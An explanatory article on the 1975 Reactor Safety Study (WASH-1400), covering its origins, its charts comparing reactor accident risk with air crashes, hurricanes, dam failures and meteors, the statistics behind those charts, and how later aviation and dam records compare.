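# The 1975 Reactor Safety Study's charts comparing nuclear accidents with dam failures, air crashes and meteors

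## The Reactor Safety Study and what its comparison charts showed

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) estimated the danger to the public from accidents at American nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work. It began in 1972 under the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and a draft came out in August 1974. By the time the final version appeared in October 1975, Congress had abolished that agency and given its regulatory duties to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

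The study has a long main report and eleven appendices, along with a twelve-page Executive Summary. Three charts in the summary compare the calculated risk of 100 nuclear plants with the risks of air crashes, dam failures, hurricanes, meteors and other hazards. Rasmussen's team wrote in the summary that its results suggested the nuclear risks were "comparatively small."

The charts were hard to draw because the team could count deaths from past air crashes and hurricanes but had no comparable record for reactors. About 50 commercial plants were running in the United States, and none had had an accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity. The team therefore had to calculate the nuclear risk, starting from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. It then plotted the result on the same axes as hazards with a long history.

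### Why the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the study

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the regulator's historian, traces the project to an older report that the Atomic Energy Commission was eager to bury. Brookhaven National Laboratory produced that report, WASH-740, in 1957 for Congress, which was then writing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents. It estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, but it had little information on how likely such an accident was. The agency polled experts and arrived at a chance of roughly one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew.

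A 1965 update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had grown and held more radioactive material. The agency tried to put that figure in context by estimating the probability of such an accident, but neither of the two estimates it got was useful to it. Planning Research Corporation, a contractor, could show from the short operating record only that a major accident was no more likely than one in 500 years of reactor operation, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The second estimate, based partly on data and partly on judgment, ranged from one in 100 million down to one in 10 million billion. The agency did not publish the update.

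The agency could not keep the update quiet either. According to Reynold Bartel's short official history, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016), Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska and a critic of nuclear power, asked to see it in 1970. The agency refused but promised a new study. Saul Levine, a member of its staff on loan to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, advised the committee to ask for one as well. In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the agency, met Rasmussen to plan the work. Hanauer had misgivings: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen warned that the result would lack precision. They went ahead because Hanauer thought that estimating consequences without probabilities would only give the agency another WASH-740.

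The comparison with other hazards had a separate origin. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that the way to win over the public was to measure the risks and benefits of all technologies and compare them. James Ramey, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission and a passionate supporter of nuclear power, saw the public relations value of this idea and added a section along the same lines. In a note on the section, the staff observed that people accept risks every day from automobiles, airplanes, subways and elevators, and proposed placing nuclear plants among them. According to Wellock, this section became the Executive Summary. The public relations motive doesn't make the curves wrong, but it helps explain why a technical study of reactor failures opens with hurricanes and meteors.

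The agency first expected the study to need a few staff members and about $200,000. It took three years and about $4 million, with 60 people contributing 70 person-years of work. Rasmussen served as a part-time consultant, and Levine ran the project from day to day. About ten of the participants were agency employees. Others came from national laboratories, universities and private firms. Boeing supplied analysts who traced how combinations of faults could disable a system, and a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked on the non-nuclear risks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission maintained that the team had taken no direction from its sponsor beyond a general charter. According to Wellock's history, however, Ramey meddled in staff assignments and resisted a full study of consequences until May 1973, when Rasmussen offered a rough first estimate that the worst accident would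 kill 1,400 people quickly and happen once in 10 billion years.

### Core melts, early deaths and latent deaths

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments are radioactive, and their decay keeps producing heat after the reactor is shut down, so the fuel still needs cooling. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel reaches about 5,000 degrees Fahrenheit and melts. Rasmussen's team held that only such a core melt could release large amounts of radioactivity. It might start with a broken pipe that drained the cooling water, followed by a failure of the emergency cooling system. It might also start with an ordinary loss of power from the grid, if the systems that shut the reactor down or remove its heat then failed too.

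The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year of operation. For the 100 plants that the industry expected to have running by about 1980, that comes to one chance in 200 each year. The sponsors had hoped for a lower figure. Regulators had long thought of a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event, and Wellock credits the 1974 draft, which put the chance at one in 17,000, with changing that view.

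The Reactor Safety Study estimated a low risk to the public because it calculated that few core melts would kill many people. In the most likely kind, much of the radioactivity would stay in the building or in the soil beneath it. Such a melt would kill fewer than one person and cause less than a million dollars in damage beyond the plant. Only about one core melt in 500 would kill more than 100 people within a short time.

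The two charts of deaths count only early fatalities, which the study defined as deaths within about a year of the accident from a high dose of radiation. They exclude latent fatalities, which are deaths from cancers that the radiation causes, mostly 10 to 40 years afterward. In a footnote, the team explained that this made the comparison consistent, since fires and air crashes also kill at once and nobody had data on the long-term harm from such events. Critics later objected that the choice left out most of the deaths a reactor accident might cause.

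### How to read a frequency-consequence curve

Rasmussen's team defined risk as frequency (events per year) multiplied by consequence (the harm done by each event). A well-known drawback of this definition is that it treats an accident that kills one person every year the same as one that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years, because both average one death a year. The team conceded that society views the second much less favorably.

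A frequency-consequence curve distinguishes such cases. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, *x*, and the vertical axis gives *F*(*x*), the expected number of events per year that kill *x* or more people. A crash that kills 300 people counts at 10, 100 and 200 deaths, so the curve can stay level or fall from left to right but never rise. When *F* is far below one, it is also very nearly the chance of at least one such event in a given year.

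Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the value by ten. Deaths run from 10 to a million, and frequencies from more than one event a year down to one in a million years. This lets a single chart show both a hazard that strikes every other year and one that strikes once in 100,000 years, which ordinary axes could not do. But it also makes large differences look small, since two curves four steps apart on the vertical axis differ by a factor of 10,000. Readers also can't see the average number of deaths per year, which equals the area under the curve on ordinary axes but not on logarithmic ones.

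The curve for 100 reactors shows one chance in 30,000 a year of 10 or more early deaths, one in 100,000 of 100 or more, and one in a million of 1,000 or more. The largest accident the team reported would kill 3,300 people, at one chance in 10 million a year. The frequency therefore falls by a factor of just over three between 10 and 100 deaths, by ten between 100 and 1,000, and by ten again between 1,000 and 3,300. The plotted line starts low and bends downward more and more steeply until it ends.

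### The three charts and their claims

The first chart compares the 100 reactors with man-made hazards, including air crashes, fires, explosions, dam failures and chlorine releases. The second compares them with tornadoes, hurricanes, earthquakes and meteors. The third covers property damage from $1 million to $100 billion and groups the other hazards into natural and "man-caused" events. Automobile accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year, but none of the charts includes them because the team had no data on single road accidents with large tolls.

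The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded from the first two charts that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. It concluded from the third that nuclear plants were about 1,000 times less likely than other sources to cause comparable large property losses. A later table in the Executive Summary gives figures for the deaths at two points along the curves.

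| Event (United States) | Yearly chance of 100 or more deaths | Yearly chance of 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Air crash | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Fire | 1 in 7 | 1 in 200 |
| Explosion | 1 in 16 | 1 in 120 |
| Toxic gas | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Tornado | 1 in 5 | very small |
| Hurricane | 1 in 5 | 1 in 25 |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 |
| Meteorite | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
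| 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Dam failures have a curve on the first chart but no row in this table. The table allows a rough check on the factor of 10,000. By its figures, a hurricane that kills 1,000 or more people is 40,000 times as likely as a reactor accident that does, a fire 5,000 times and an air crash 500 times, so the factor of 10,000 is a round number from the middle of a wide range. For all the hazards other than meteorites combined, the ratio is closer to 75,000.

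The rows also differ greatly in how quickly accidents become rarer as the death toll rises. Earthquakes that kill 1,000 people are only two and a half times rarer than those that kill 100, but for air crashes the difference is a factor of 1,000, because few airplanes carry more than a few hundred people. How a reactor compares with an air crash therefore depends on the size of the accident.

The summary has no such table for property damage, but its text allows a similar check. The team estimated the chance of a billion-dollar reactor accident at one in a million per reactor-year, or one in 10,000 a year for 100 plants. It expected a billion-dollar earthquake about once in 50 years, which is 200 times as often. Four hurricanes in the previous ten years had each caused between half a billion and five billion dollars of damage, and including them does bring the ratio to the order of a thousand.

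Many entries in the table came from historical records. Where no such event had happened, the team calculated the chance using methods it described as similar to those it had used for the reactors. The layout doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of number, so the reactor entries, which are not based on any recorded accidents, look as reliable as the hurricane entries, which are based on dozens of recorded storms.

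### Reactors and meteors

The last two rows of the table are identical, and the nuclear figure can be derived in two ways. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in 100 million per reactor-year. A hundred plants accumulate 100 reactor-years in every calendar year, so the chance for all of them is one in a million a year, since simple multiplication is accurate enough for chances this small. The second way starts from core melts. The study expected one in 200 years among the hundred plants, and on its figures about one core melt in 5,000 would kill 1,000 people or more, which again gives one in a million a year.

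The team assumed that all 100 plants carried the same risk on average, although it had examined only two of them in detail. It argued that most of the others were newer and probably safer, so the total was, if anything, too high. For the same reason, it did not extend the calculation to the 1,000 reactors that forecasters then expected by 2000.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission remarked that the reactor accident probability of one in a million a year "coincides with" the probability that a meteor would strike a US population center and kill 1,000 people. Both probabilities were calculated, though readers could easily mistake them for figures based on experience. Neither a meteor nor a reactor accident had ever killed 1,000 Americans.

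Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had made a similar comparison to Congress in 1974, saying that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Bartel notes that some people thought such comparisons inappropriate because the reactor estimates were so uncertain. By contrast, the odds of a poker hand can be calculated exactly from the cards in the deck.

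### One chance in five billion

The Executive Summary also has a table of an American's yearly risk of death from different causes. Using 1969 figures, the team put the risk at one in 4,000 for motor vehicles, one in 10,000 for falls and one in two million for lightning. It put the risk from accidents at 100 nuclear plants at one in five billion.

To get this number, the Reactor Safety Study averaged over its whole range of calculated accidents, which gave 0.003 early deaths a year, and divided by the 15 million people who lived within 25 miles of a reactor, the only people it considered at risk of early effects. The other rows divide by the entire population. Doing the same for reactors would have made their risk about thirteen times smaller.

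The average of 0.003 deaths a year is harder to interpret, because almost every year would have no deaths and a very rare one might have hundreds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main report includes a warning that such an average is meaningful only when it represents many repeated events, which reactor accidents were not. The team still thought it had some value for comparisons.

Notes beneath the charts give the uncertainty as error factors, by which an estimate is multiplied and divided to get its upper and lower bounds. For reactors on the two charts of deaths, the factors in either direction are 5 for probability and 4 for the number of deaths. For the other hazards, the probability of the largest event on record has a factor of 5 upward and 20 downward, and smaller events have smaller factors. Taken literally, these factors make the probability of reactor accidents that had never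 happened less uncertain than the probability of the largest recorded disasters.

The Reactor Safety Study compared nuclear risks with others but "made no judgment on the acceptability of nuclear risks." It said that judgment belonged to a broader segment of society than the people who had done the study. This statement closes the introduction to the Executive Summary. Two pages earlier, the study reported that the risks were comparatively small and suggested that this information might help determine how far the country should rely on nuclear power.

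## Curves counted from past air crashes and hurricanes

Hurricanes and air crashes have killed people often enough for Rasmussen's team to calculate their frequency from lists of past disasters. The team chose a number of deaths, counted the events that had killed at least that many people, and divided by the number of years the list covered. They plotted the result as a point, repeated the calculation for other numbers of deaths, and drew a curve through the points. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main report describes such curves as observations of actual occurrences "plus some small extrapolation." That description fits the hurricane curve, but the air-crash curve is extrapolated beyond a few hundred deaths.

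### Counting hurricanes

The team used a Department of Commerce list of 51 hurricanes that struck the United States between 1900 and 1972, a span of 73 years. Five of them killed more than 400 people, so the curve has a point at 400 deaths and a frequency of 5/73, or about 0.07 a year, which is about one every 15 years. Thirty-two killed 11 or more people, a frequency of 32/73, or 0.44 a year. The deadliest, at Galveston, Texas, in 1900, killed 6,000, and one event in 73 years is a frequency of about 0.014 a year.

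Counting the deaths in past hurricanes does not require a theory of how hurricanes kill people. The count includes a storm whether people died from wind, flooding, a late warning or a cause that nobody would have thought to put in a model. When the record contains many events, the result is hard to dispute.

The curve is based on few events at the highest death tolls. Only two hurricanes killed more than 1,000 people, an average of one every 37 years. The Executive Summary gives one every 25 years, presumably because the team read the figure from a smooth line that passes above the plotted point. The 1900 Galveston hurricane accounts for nearly half of the 12,577 deaths on the list. The main report's table of individual risks gives an average of 90 hurricane deaths a year, but that average starts in 1901. Starting in 1900, to include Galveston, raises it to 172.

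Dividing by 73 also assumes that hurricanes were as likely to kill in 1972 as in 1900. The team doubted this because it thought better forecasting and communications had made another Galveston considerably less likely. It therefore thought the error band should lie mostly below the point for 6,000 deaths. All five hurricanes with more than 400 deaths came before 1939. At a steady rate of 0.068 a year, there would be about a one in ten chance of no more in the following 34 years, so the gap suggests an improvement but doesn't prove it. The team also warned against assuming that such a disaster could no longer happen. A hurricane had killed 323 people as recently as 1969, and tornadoes killed 271 on a single day in April 1965 despite a working warning system. The growing population of the eastern states also put more people in the path of a severe storm.

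The team used only the 21 years from 1952 to 1972 for property damage, because damage per hurricane had risen so fast that older storms were a poor guide. The hurricane chart in the main report combines a curve for deaths based on 73 years of data with a curve for damage based on 21. Neither choice is clearly better, since a long record has more events but a short one is closer to present conditions.

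The deadliest American earthquake on the team's list, at San Francisco in 1906, killed about 750 people. The team moved the earthquake curve above the historical record because a repeat would probably kill more. It also drew on a federal study of Los Angeles, which estimated that an earthquake of a size expected about once a century would kill 10,000 to 20,000 people. The Executive Summary gives a chance of one in 50 a year for an earthquake with 1,000 or more deaths, which can't be a simple count because the list has no such earthquake. The worst fire in the team's record of American fires since 1900 killed 602 people. The list of explosions has one with 1,100 deaths, but it covers the whole world. Hurricanes are the only hazard in the Executive Summary's table for which the team could count at least two events that each killed 1,000 or more Americans.

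### Where the factors of 5 and 20 come from

Five storms in 73 years do not settle the true frequency, since chance alone might have produced three or eight. To allow for this, the team treated each hazard as a Poisson process, in which events happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. Suppose that *r* events on a list exceed a given number of deaths. The best estimate of their frequency is *r* divided by the number of years. For the 95 percent upper bound, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission multiplied this estimate by

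χ²(0.95; 2*r* + 2) / 2*r*

and for the 5 percent lower bound it divided the estimate by

2*r* / χ²(0.05; 2*r*).

Here χ²(*p*; *n*) is the value that a chi-square variable with *n* degrees of freedom stays below with probability *p*. Published tables list these values, which give exact bounds for a Poisson count. The main report lists five cases.

| Events counted (*r*) | Multiply by, for the upper bound | Divide by, for the lower bound |
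|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 19.4 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The row for a single event is easy to check by hand. Let *m* be the true average number of events in a record of this length. The chance of no events is *e*^(−*m*), and the chance of exactly one is *m* times that. The upper bound is the value of *m* at which the chance of one event or fewer is 5 percent. Solving *e*^(−*m*)(1 + *m*) = 0.05 gives *m* = 4.74. The lower bound is the value at which the chance of at least one event is 5 percent, and solving 1 − *e*^(−*m*) = 0.05 gives *m* = 0.051, or about a twentieth. The downward factor is much larger because a single disaster may be very bad luck, while a process that averaged more than five disasters would seldom produce only one.

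With 50 events, chance matters much less. The typical random variation in a Poisson count is about the square root of the count, so a count of 50 typically varies by about 7, or 14 percent. The bounds are wider, at about 30 percent.

The deadliest event on any list has *r* = 1. The factors of 5 and 1/20 in the notes on the comparison charts are 4.7 and 1/19.4, rounded. They depend only on *r*, so they are the same for hurricanes, fires and air crashes. The formulas give the following ranges for the list of hurricanes.

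| Deaths | Hurricanes, 1900–1972 | Frequency per year | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 or more | 32 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 100 or more | 13 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| More than 400 | 5 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 or more | 2 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.086 |
| 6,000 or more | 1 | 0.014 | 0.0007 | 0.065 |

A hurricane as deadly as Galveston's could thus occur anywhere from once in 15 years to once in 1,400. The main report put the number of events at the low end of its curves at roughly 50, which was generous. The list of earthquakes has only seven with ten or more deaths, so even the best-supported part of the earthquake curve is uncertain by a factor of about two.

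These factors cover only random variation in the number of recorded events. They assume a constant rate, so they ignore better warnings and growing cities. They also stop at the largest recorded event, although the lines on the charts continue beyond it, because *r* is then zero and the formulas no longer work. A record without events gives only an upper limit on the frequency, which is about three divided by the number of years. At that frequency, the chance of recording no events is *e*^(−3), or about 0.05.

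### The air-crash curve

The team had only 14 years of data on aircraft. It counted 67 major crashes worldwide between 1960 and 1973, of which 40 killed between 50 and 100 people, 21 between 100 and 150, and six between 150 and 200. Sixteen happened in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that the United States had 1.2 crashes a year with more than 50 deaths, 0.47 with more than 100, and 0.11 with more than 150.

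The last two figures are not plain counts, since over 14 years they would mean 6.6 and 1.5 crashes. The main report doesn't explain them, but assuming that the 16 American crashes had the same mix of sizes as the 67 worldwide gives similar figures, 0.46 and 0.10. The team did report using a similar method for explosions. It took the shape of the curve from 44 explosions worldwide, then halved the frequencies because 22 of them had occurred in the United States. This method bases the large-accident end of a curve on more events, but it works only if American accidents resemble foreign ones.

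No crash on the list killed more than 200 people. Almost all the victims were on board, so the team reasoned that deaths on board could not go much above 350, about the capacity of the largest aircraft. Four of the crashes also killed at least five people on the ground, and one killed 71. American commercial air accidents killed roughly 200 people a year, about 20 of them on the ground.

The team extended the curve past 350 deaths using a March 1974 report by David Okrent, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues. Okrent's group had estimated how often an airplane might crash into a football stadium, a racetrack or another large crowd, and how many people it would kill. The right-hand part of the curve is based on a single point that represents those estimates. The team thought the extension reasonable because the country had many theaters, shopping centers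 and stadiums.

The Executive Summary's yearly chance of one in two for air crashes with 100 or more deaths therefore comes from counting past crashes, but its chance of one in 2,000 for crashes with 1,000 or more deaths depends on Okrent's calculation. The crash record is of little use for checking the second figure. With no crash above 200 deaths in 14 years, the upper limit on the frequency of such crashes is 3/14 a year, or about one in five years. Frequencies of one in 20 years and one in 2,000 years are both consistent with that record. The team also used calculation to extend or build the dam and meteor curves.

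### The aviation record since 1973

The 1974 draft of the study cited other industries, including aviation, as evidence that safety improves with experience. The Scientists' Institute for Public Information and Amory Lovins, a critic of nuclear power, called this argument "facile and unconvincing" and said the number of crashes per flight had stayed fairly constant. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied in its *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975) with a graph of fatal accidents per takeoff or landing on American airlines from 1962 to 1973, which shows the rate clearly falling.

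Data from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics also support that answer. American airlines had 17 fatal accidents in 1960 and eight in 1970, although they flew more than twice as many miles in 1970. Deaths per 100 million aircraft-miles fell from 44 to 5.4. If the rate was falling, a curve that averaged the years from 1960 to 1973 was already out of date when the team drew it.

The curve still matched later crashes fairly well for a while. At its rate of 0.47 a year, about six years in any 16 should have at least one crash with more than 100 deaths. *Accidents, Fatalities, and Rates, 1975-1996*, a table for scheduled American airlines, lists 100 or more deaths in eight of the 16 years from 1975 to 1990. The comparison is rough, because a yearly total can combine several crashes, and the 285 deaths in 1988 include the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland. The airlines had 987 deaths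 in the first eight years of that period and 907 in the second eight, while the hours they flew rose by about half, so safer flying roughly offset the heavier traffic.

Later, safety improved much faster than traffic grew. US National Transportation Safety Board figures in AeroSafety World's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) show that the fatal accident rate fell from 0.030 per 100,000 flight hours in 1983–2000 to 0.006 in 2001–2017. Worldwide, the chance of dying on a flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra described in MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

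In November 2001 an American Airlines jet crashed in New York and killed 265 people. In the 24 years from 2002 to 2025, no airline accident in the United States killed as many as 100. The study's curve would have predicted about 11 such crashes in that time. Dividing by 2.5, the study's downward factor for a count of five, still gives four or five. The factors were calculated correctly, but the crash rate had not stayed constant.

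The worst American accident of those years was the collision of a regional jet with an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. Ma (2025), reporting in *Fortune* that week, noted the long improvement in safety but quoted an aviation expert who saw a troubling recent trend. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights worldwide in 2025 and 394 deaths on board, up from 244 the year before. The Washington collision and an Air India crash accounted for more than 77 percent of those deaths, so the year's toll is a poor guide to safety. The fatal accident rate still fell over the longer term, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

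Two accidents soon exceeded the supposed limit of about 350 deaths on board. Two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killing 583 people, and a Japanese 747 crashed in 1985, killing 520 of the 524 people aboard. Both accidents happened outside the United States, but a collision between two full aircraft or the crash of a plane with more seats was possible there too.

On 11 September 2001 hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon and killed about 2,700 people on the ground. The study had put the chance of an air crash with 1,000 or more deaths at one in 2,000 a year, which comes to a little over 1 percent for the 26 years since 1975. The attacks don't refute that figure, because the study covered only accidents. But the curve would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge how many people an airplane might kill.

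The same choice of scope affects any curve counted today. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* includes the people who died aboard the aircraft hijacked on September 11, 2001, but excludes those who died on the ground, so a curve from that series would have no event with 1,000 deaths. If an analyst counted the deaths on the ground and treated the attacks as one event, the curve would have one such event in the 66 years from 1960 to 2025. The study's factors for a single event would then give a frequency between one in 14 years and one in 1,300 years.

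## Dam and meteor curves extended or built by calculation

The dam curve, like the hurricane curve, starts from a list of past disasters. The list has only eight entries, and only one killed more than 1,000 people, so Rasmussen's team supported the far end of the curve with a short calculation. The team had no list for meteors and took the deaths from a calculation published in 1968 by V. E. Blake of Sandia Laboratories, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Both curves look the same on the charts as those based on counts of past events, although reviewers asked the team to mark where the data ended.

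### Eight dam failures

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main report lists failures of American dams, levees and reservoirs from 1889 to 1972. Histories of dam failures contradict two of the entries.

| Year in the study | Place | Deaths in the study | Other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Johnstown, Pennsylvania | about 2,000 | 2,209 deaths |
| 1890 | Walnut Grove, Arizona | 150 | |
| 1894 | Mill River, Massachusetts | 143 | 1874; 138 or 139 deaths |
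| 1900 | Austin, Pennsylvania | 8 | 1911; about 78 deaths |
| 1928 | St. Francis, California | about 450 | over 450 deaths |
| 1955 | Yuba City, California (levee) | about 38 | |
| 1963 | Baldwin Hills, Los Angeles (reservoir) | 5 | 5 deaths |
| 1972 | Buffalo Creek, West Virginia | 125 | 125 deaths |

The Association of State Dam Safety Officials dates the Mill River failure to 16 May 1874, twenty years earlier than the study does, and counts 138 dead, 43 of them children under ten. A table of historic failures in NS Energy, a trade publication, gives the same date but 139 deaths. The study's Austin entry seems to combine two disasters. A dam across the Colorado River at Austin, Texas, broke in April 1900, and another at Austin, Pennsylvania, in 1911. The study's date and small death toll fit the Texas failure.

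Neither mistake changes the curve much. Five of the eight failures killed 100 or more people, a frequency of 0.060 a year over 84 years. With its correct date, Mill River falls outside the period, and the frequency drops to 4/84, or 0.048. The Pennsylvania dam failure killed fewer than 100 people, so it doesn't affect this frequency.

Deciding what to count matters at least as much. The list leaves out the Canyon Lake Dam in Rapid City, South Dakota, which broke in June 1972 during a flash flood that killed more than 200 people. It is hard to say how many of them would have lived if the dam had held.

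Johnstown accounts for more than two-thirds of the 2,919 deaths on the list, and above about 450 deaths it is the only data point. Based on the Poisson factors for a single event, the true frequency of a failure that deadly could be anywhere from once in 18 years to once in 1,600 years.

### Twenty dams, one in 10,000 and one half

To judge how often a dam failure might kill 10,000 people, the team multiplied three numbers:

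20 dams × 10⁻⁴ failures per dam per year × 0.5 = 10⁻³ per year

The calculation for dams multiplies the number of large dams with many people living below them by the yearly chance that a given dam fails and the chance that a failure kills 10,000 people. The result is one such disaster every 1,000 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said this agreed "quite well" with the line extended from the eight historical failures.

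The figure of 20 dams is the most reliable of the three inputs, though it is probably too low. The main report says that the country had "over a hundred" major dams and that at least 20 percent of them stood above substantial populations. Both figures are minimums, but doubling the number of dams would only double the result. The 20 percent comes from *Estimates of the risks associated with dam failure* (Ayyaswamy, 1974), a University of California, Los Angeles, report that the study cites under David Okrent's name.

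The failure rate is less well supported. The team took it from a talk that P. F. Gast of Argonne National Laboratory gave to the American Nuclear Society in June 1973, on why the public felt differently about nuclear and hydroelectric safety. A National Academies report on how well dams should withstand floods and earthquakes allows a rough check. It put the world's significant dam failures at about ten per decade, or one a year. The world had roughly 35,000 large dams in the 1980s, about half of them in China, so the annual failure rate was about one in 35,000 per dam, or one in 17,000 if the ten failures leave out China. Gast's rate looks somewhat high for an average large dam but is the right order of magnitude.

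An average is a poor guide to 20 particular dams, though. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs many large dams in the American West, estimates failure probabilities separately for different categories of dam and different ways of failing. It also calculates what the figures would be if a failure happened tomorrow, even in categories that have never had one. This is a sensible check for a sample as small as the study's 20 dams. If one of them had failed in its first 50 years, the observed rate for the group would have been one in 1,000 per dam-year, ten times Gast's figure.

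One of these dams may have come close to failing in February 1971, when an earthquake badly damaged the Van Norman Dam above Los Angeles. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the dam "almost failed" and that a failure would probably have killed 70,000 people or more. At the assumed rate, a group of 20 dams should have one failure in 500 years. A near failure doesn't contradict that rate, but it gives no reason to think the rate was too high for these dams.

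The factor of one half is a guess, which the main report introduces with the word "if." Ayyaswamy's range for deaths from a single failure was 1,000 to 100,000. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 10,000, so the team in effect assumed that half of all failures would fall in the upper half.

The number of deaths from a dam failure depends on who is downstream and whether they have time to leave. The St. Francis Dam flood came in the middle of the night, destroyed more than 1,200 homes and killed over 450 people. At Buffalo Creek, where a coal-waste dam gave way, 125 people died and over 500 homes were lost. The Baldwin Hills reservoir broke above a crowded part of Los Angeles in the afternoon, after police had begun to clear the streets. It destroyed 41 homes, damaged more than 1,000 others and killed five people. The Bureau of Reclamation (2015) warns that estimates of deaths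 from dam failures are highly uncertain, because past failures have killed anywhere from nobody to thousands.

Since the three inputs are multiplied together, so are their errors.

| Dams | Failures per dam-year | Chance of 10,000 deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | once in 1,000 years |
| 40 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | once in 500 years |
| 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | once in 100 years |
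| 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | once in 10,000 years |
| 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | once in 10,000 years |
| 40 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | once in 50 years |
| 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | once in 100,000 years |

The last two rows are extremes and differ by a factor of 2,000. Even the lowest result is ten times the study's figure for a reactor accident with a tenth as many deaths. If the reactor figure is right, dams are worse under any reasonable choice of inputs, and the comparison depends far more on the nuclear curve than on the dam curve.

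The agreement between the calculation and the historical line is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on how one extends the line. Between 100 and 2,000 deaths, the frequency falls from five events in 84 years to one. A straight line through those two points on the logarithmic chart reaches 10,000 deaths at about once in 200 years, five times the calculated frequency. A line that bends downward can pass through the calculated point. The record can't rule out such a line, because 84 years without a failure that killed 10,000 people shows only that such failures happen less often than about once in 28 years.

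The historical failures also involve a different kind of dam. The South Fork Dam, which destroyed Johnstown, held back a private club's fishing lake. The Mill River dam was 43 feet high and served factories, and the Buffalo Creek dam was a heap of mining waste. None of these would belong among the country's hundred major dams. If every failure of the 20 large dams killed at least 1,000 people, the team's numbers would imply a disaster of that size once in 500 years, while the historical record shows one in 84 years. Small, badly built dams with towns below them, which the calculation leaves out, could easily account for the difference.

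### Dam failures since 1975

In August 1975, two months before the final version of the study appeared, a typhoon stalled over Henan province in China and broke the Banqiao Dam and dozens of smaller ones. Chinese authorities kept the disaster secret for years, and estimates of the death toll range from 26,000 to more than 200,000, depending partly on whether they include deaths from the famine and disease that followed. In September 2023, a storm broke two dams above Derna in Libya. The flood swept whole neighborhoods into the sea and killed at least several thousand people, or more than 10,000 by some counts.

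No failure on the American list has a death toll close to these, so they are the best evidence that 10,000 deaths from a dam failure was a realistic figure, not one exaggerated to make reactors look good. They are weaker evidence of how often such a failure might happen in the United States, where dams, warnings and building patterns differ. In both cases one storm destroyed several dams. The study's formula treats the failures of its 20 dams as independent, which gives a fair count of failures but leaves out the possibility that several floods arrive together.

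The Teton Dam in Idaho, a new federal dam about 300 feet high, failed in June 1976, eight months after the study came out, while its reservoir was filling for the first time. At a failure rate of one in 10,000 per dam per year, a group of 100 major dams should average one failure a century. A failure in the first year is mildly surprising at that rate, but a constant yearly rate ignores the fact that a dam is most likely to fail during its first filling. Eleven people died. The dam broke in the late morning, after workers had watched the leak grow for hours and most people downstream had heard a warning.

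No American dam failure between 1973 and 2025 killed as many as 100 people. At the study's rate of 0.06 a year, about three such failures would be expected. The chance of none is about 4 percent, or 8 percent if Mill River, which ASDSO places in the years before dam safety laws, is removed from the list. American dams have therefore probably become safer. Better warning has also helped. When the Edenville and Sanford dams in Michigan broke in May 2020, about 10,000 people had to leave their homes and nobody died.

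This record looks different if levees count, as they do in the study's table. Levees and floodwalls failed in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and the water killed many hundreds of people, more than any American dam failure since Johnstown. The study attributed the San Francisco fire of 1906 to the earthquake that started it, and by that rule the New Orleans deaths belong on the hurricane curve. The rule avoids counting a disaster twice, but it limits the dam curve to failures that aren't attributed to another kind of disaster.

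The main report acknowledged these links. It noted that an earthquake might break a dam, and that the federal estimate of deaths in a Los Angeles earthquake became "substantially larger" if certain dams gave way. A dam failure can also threaten a reactor, though the 1975 chart shows dam failures and reactor accidents as separate lines. In *issue 204 flooding nuclear power plant sites following upstream dam failures*, the NRC agreed that the danger to plants below dams warranted further evaluation, but maintained that the plants protected the public.

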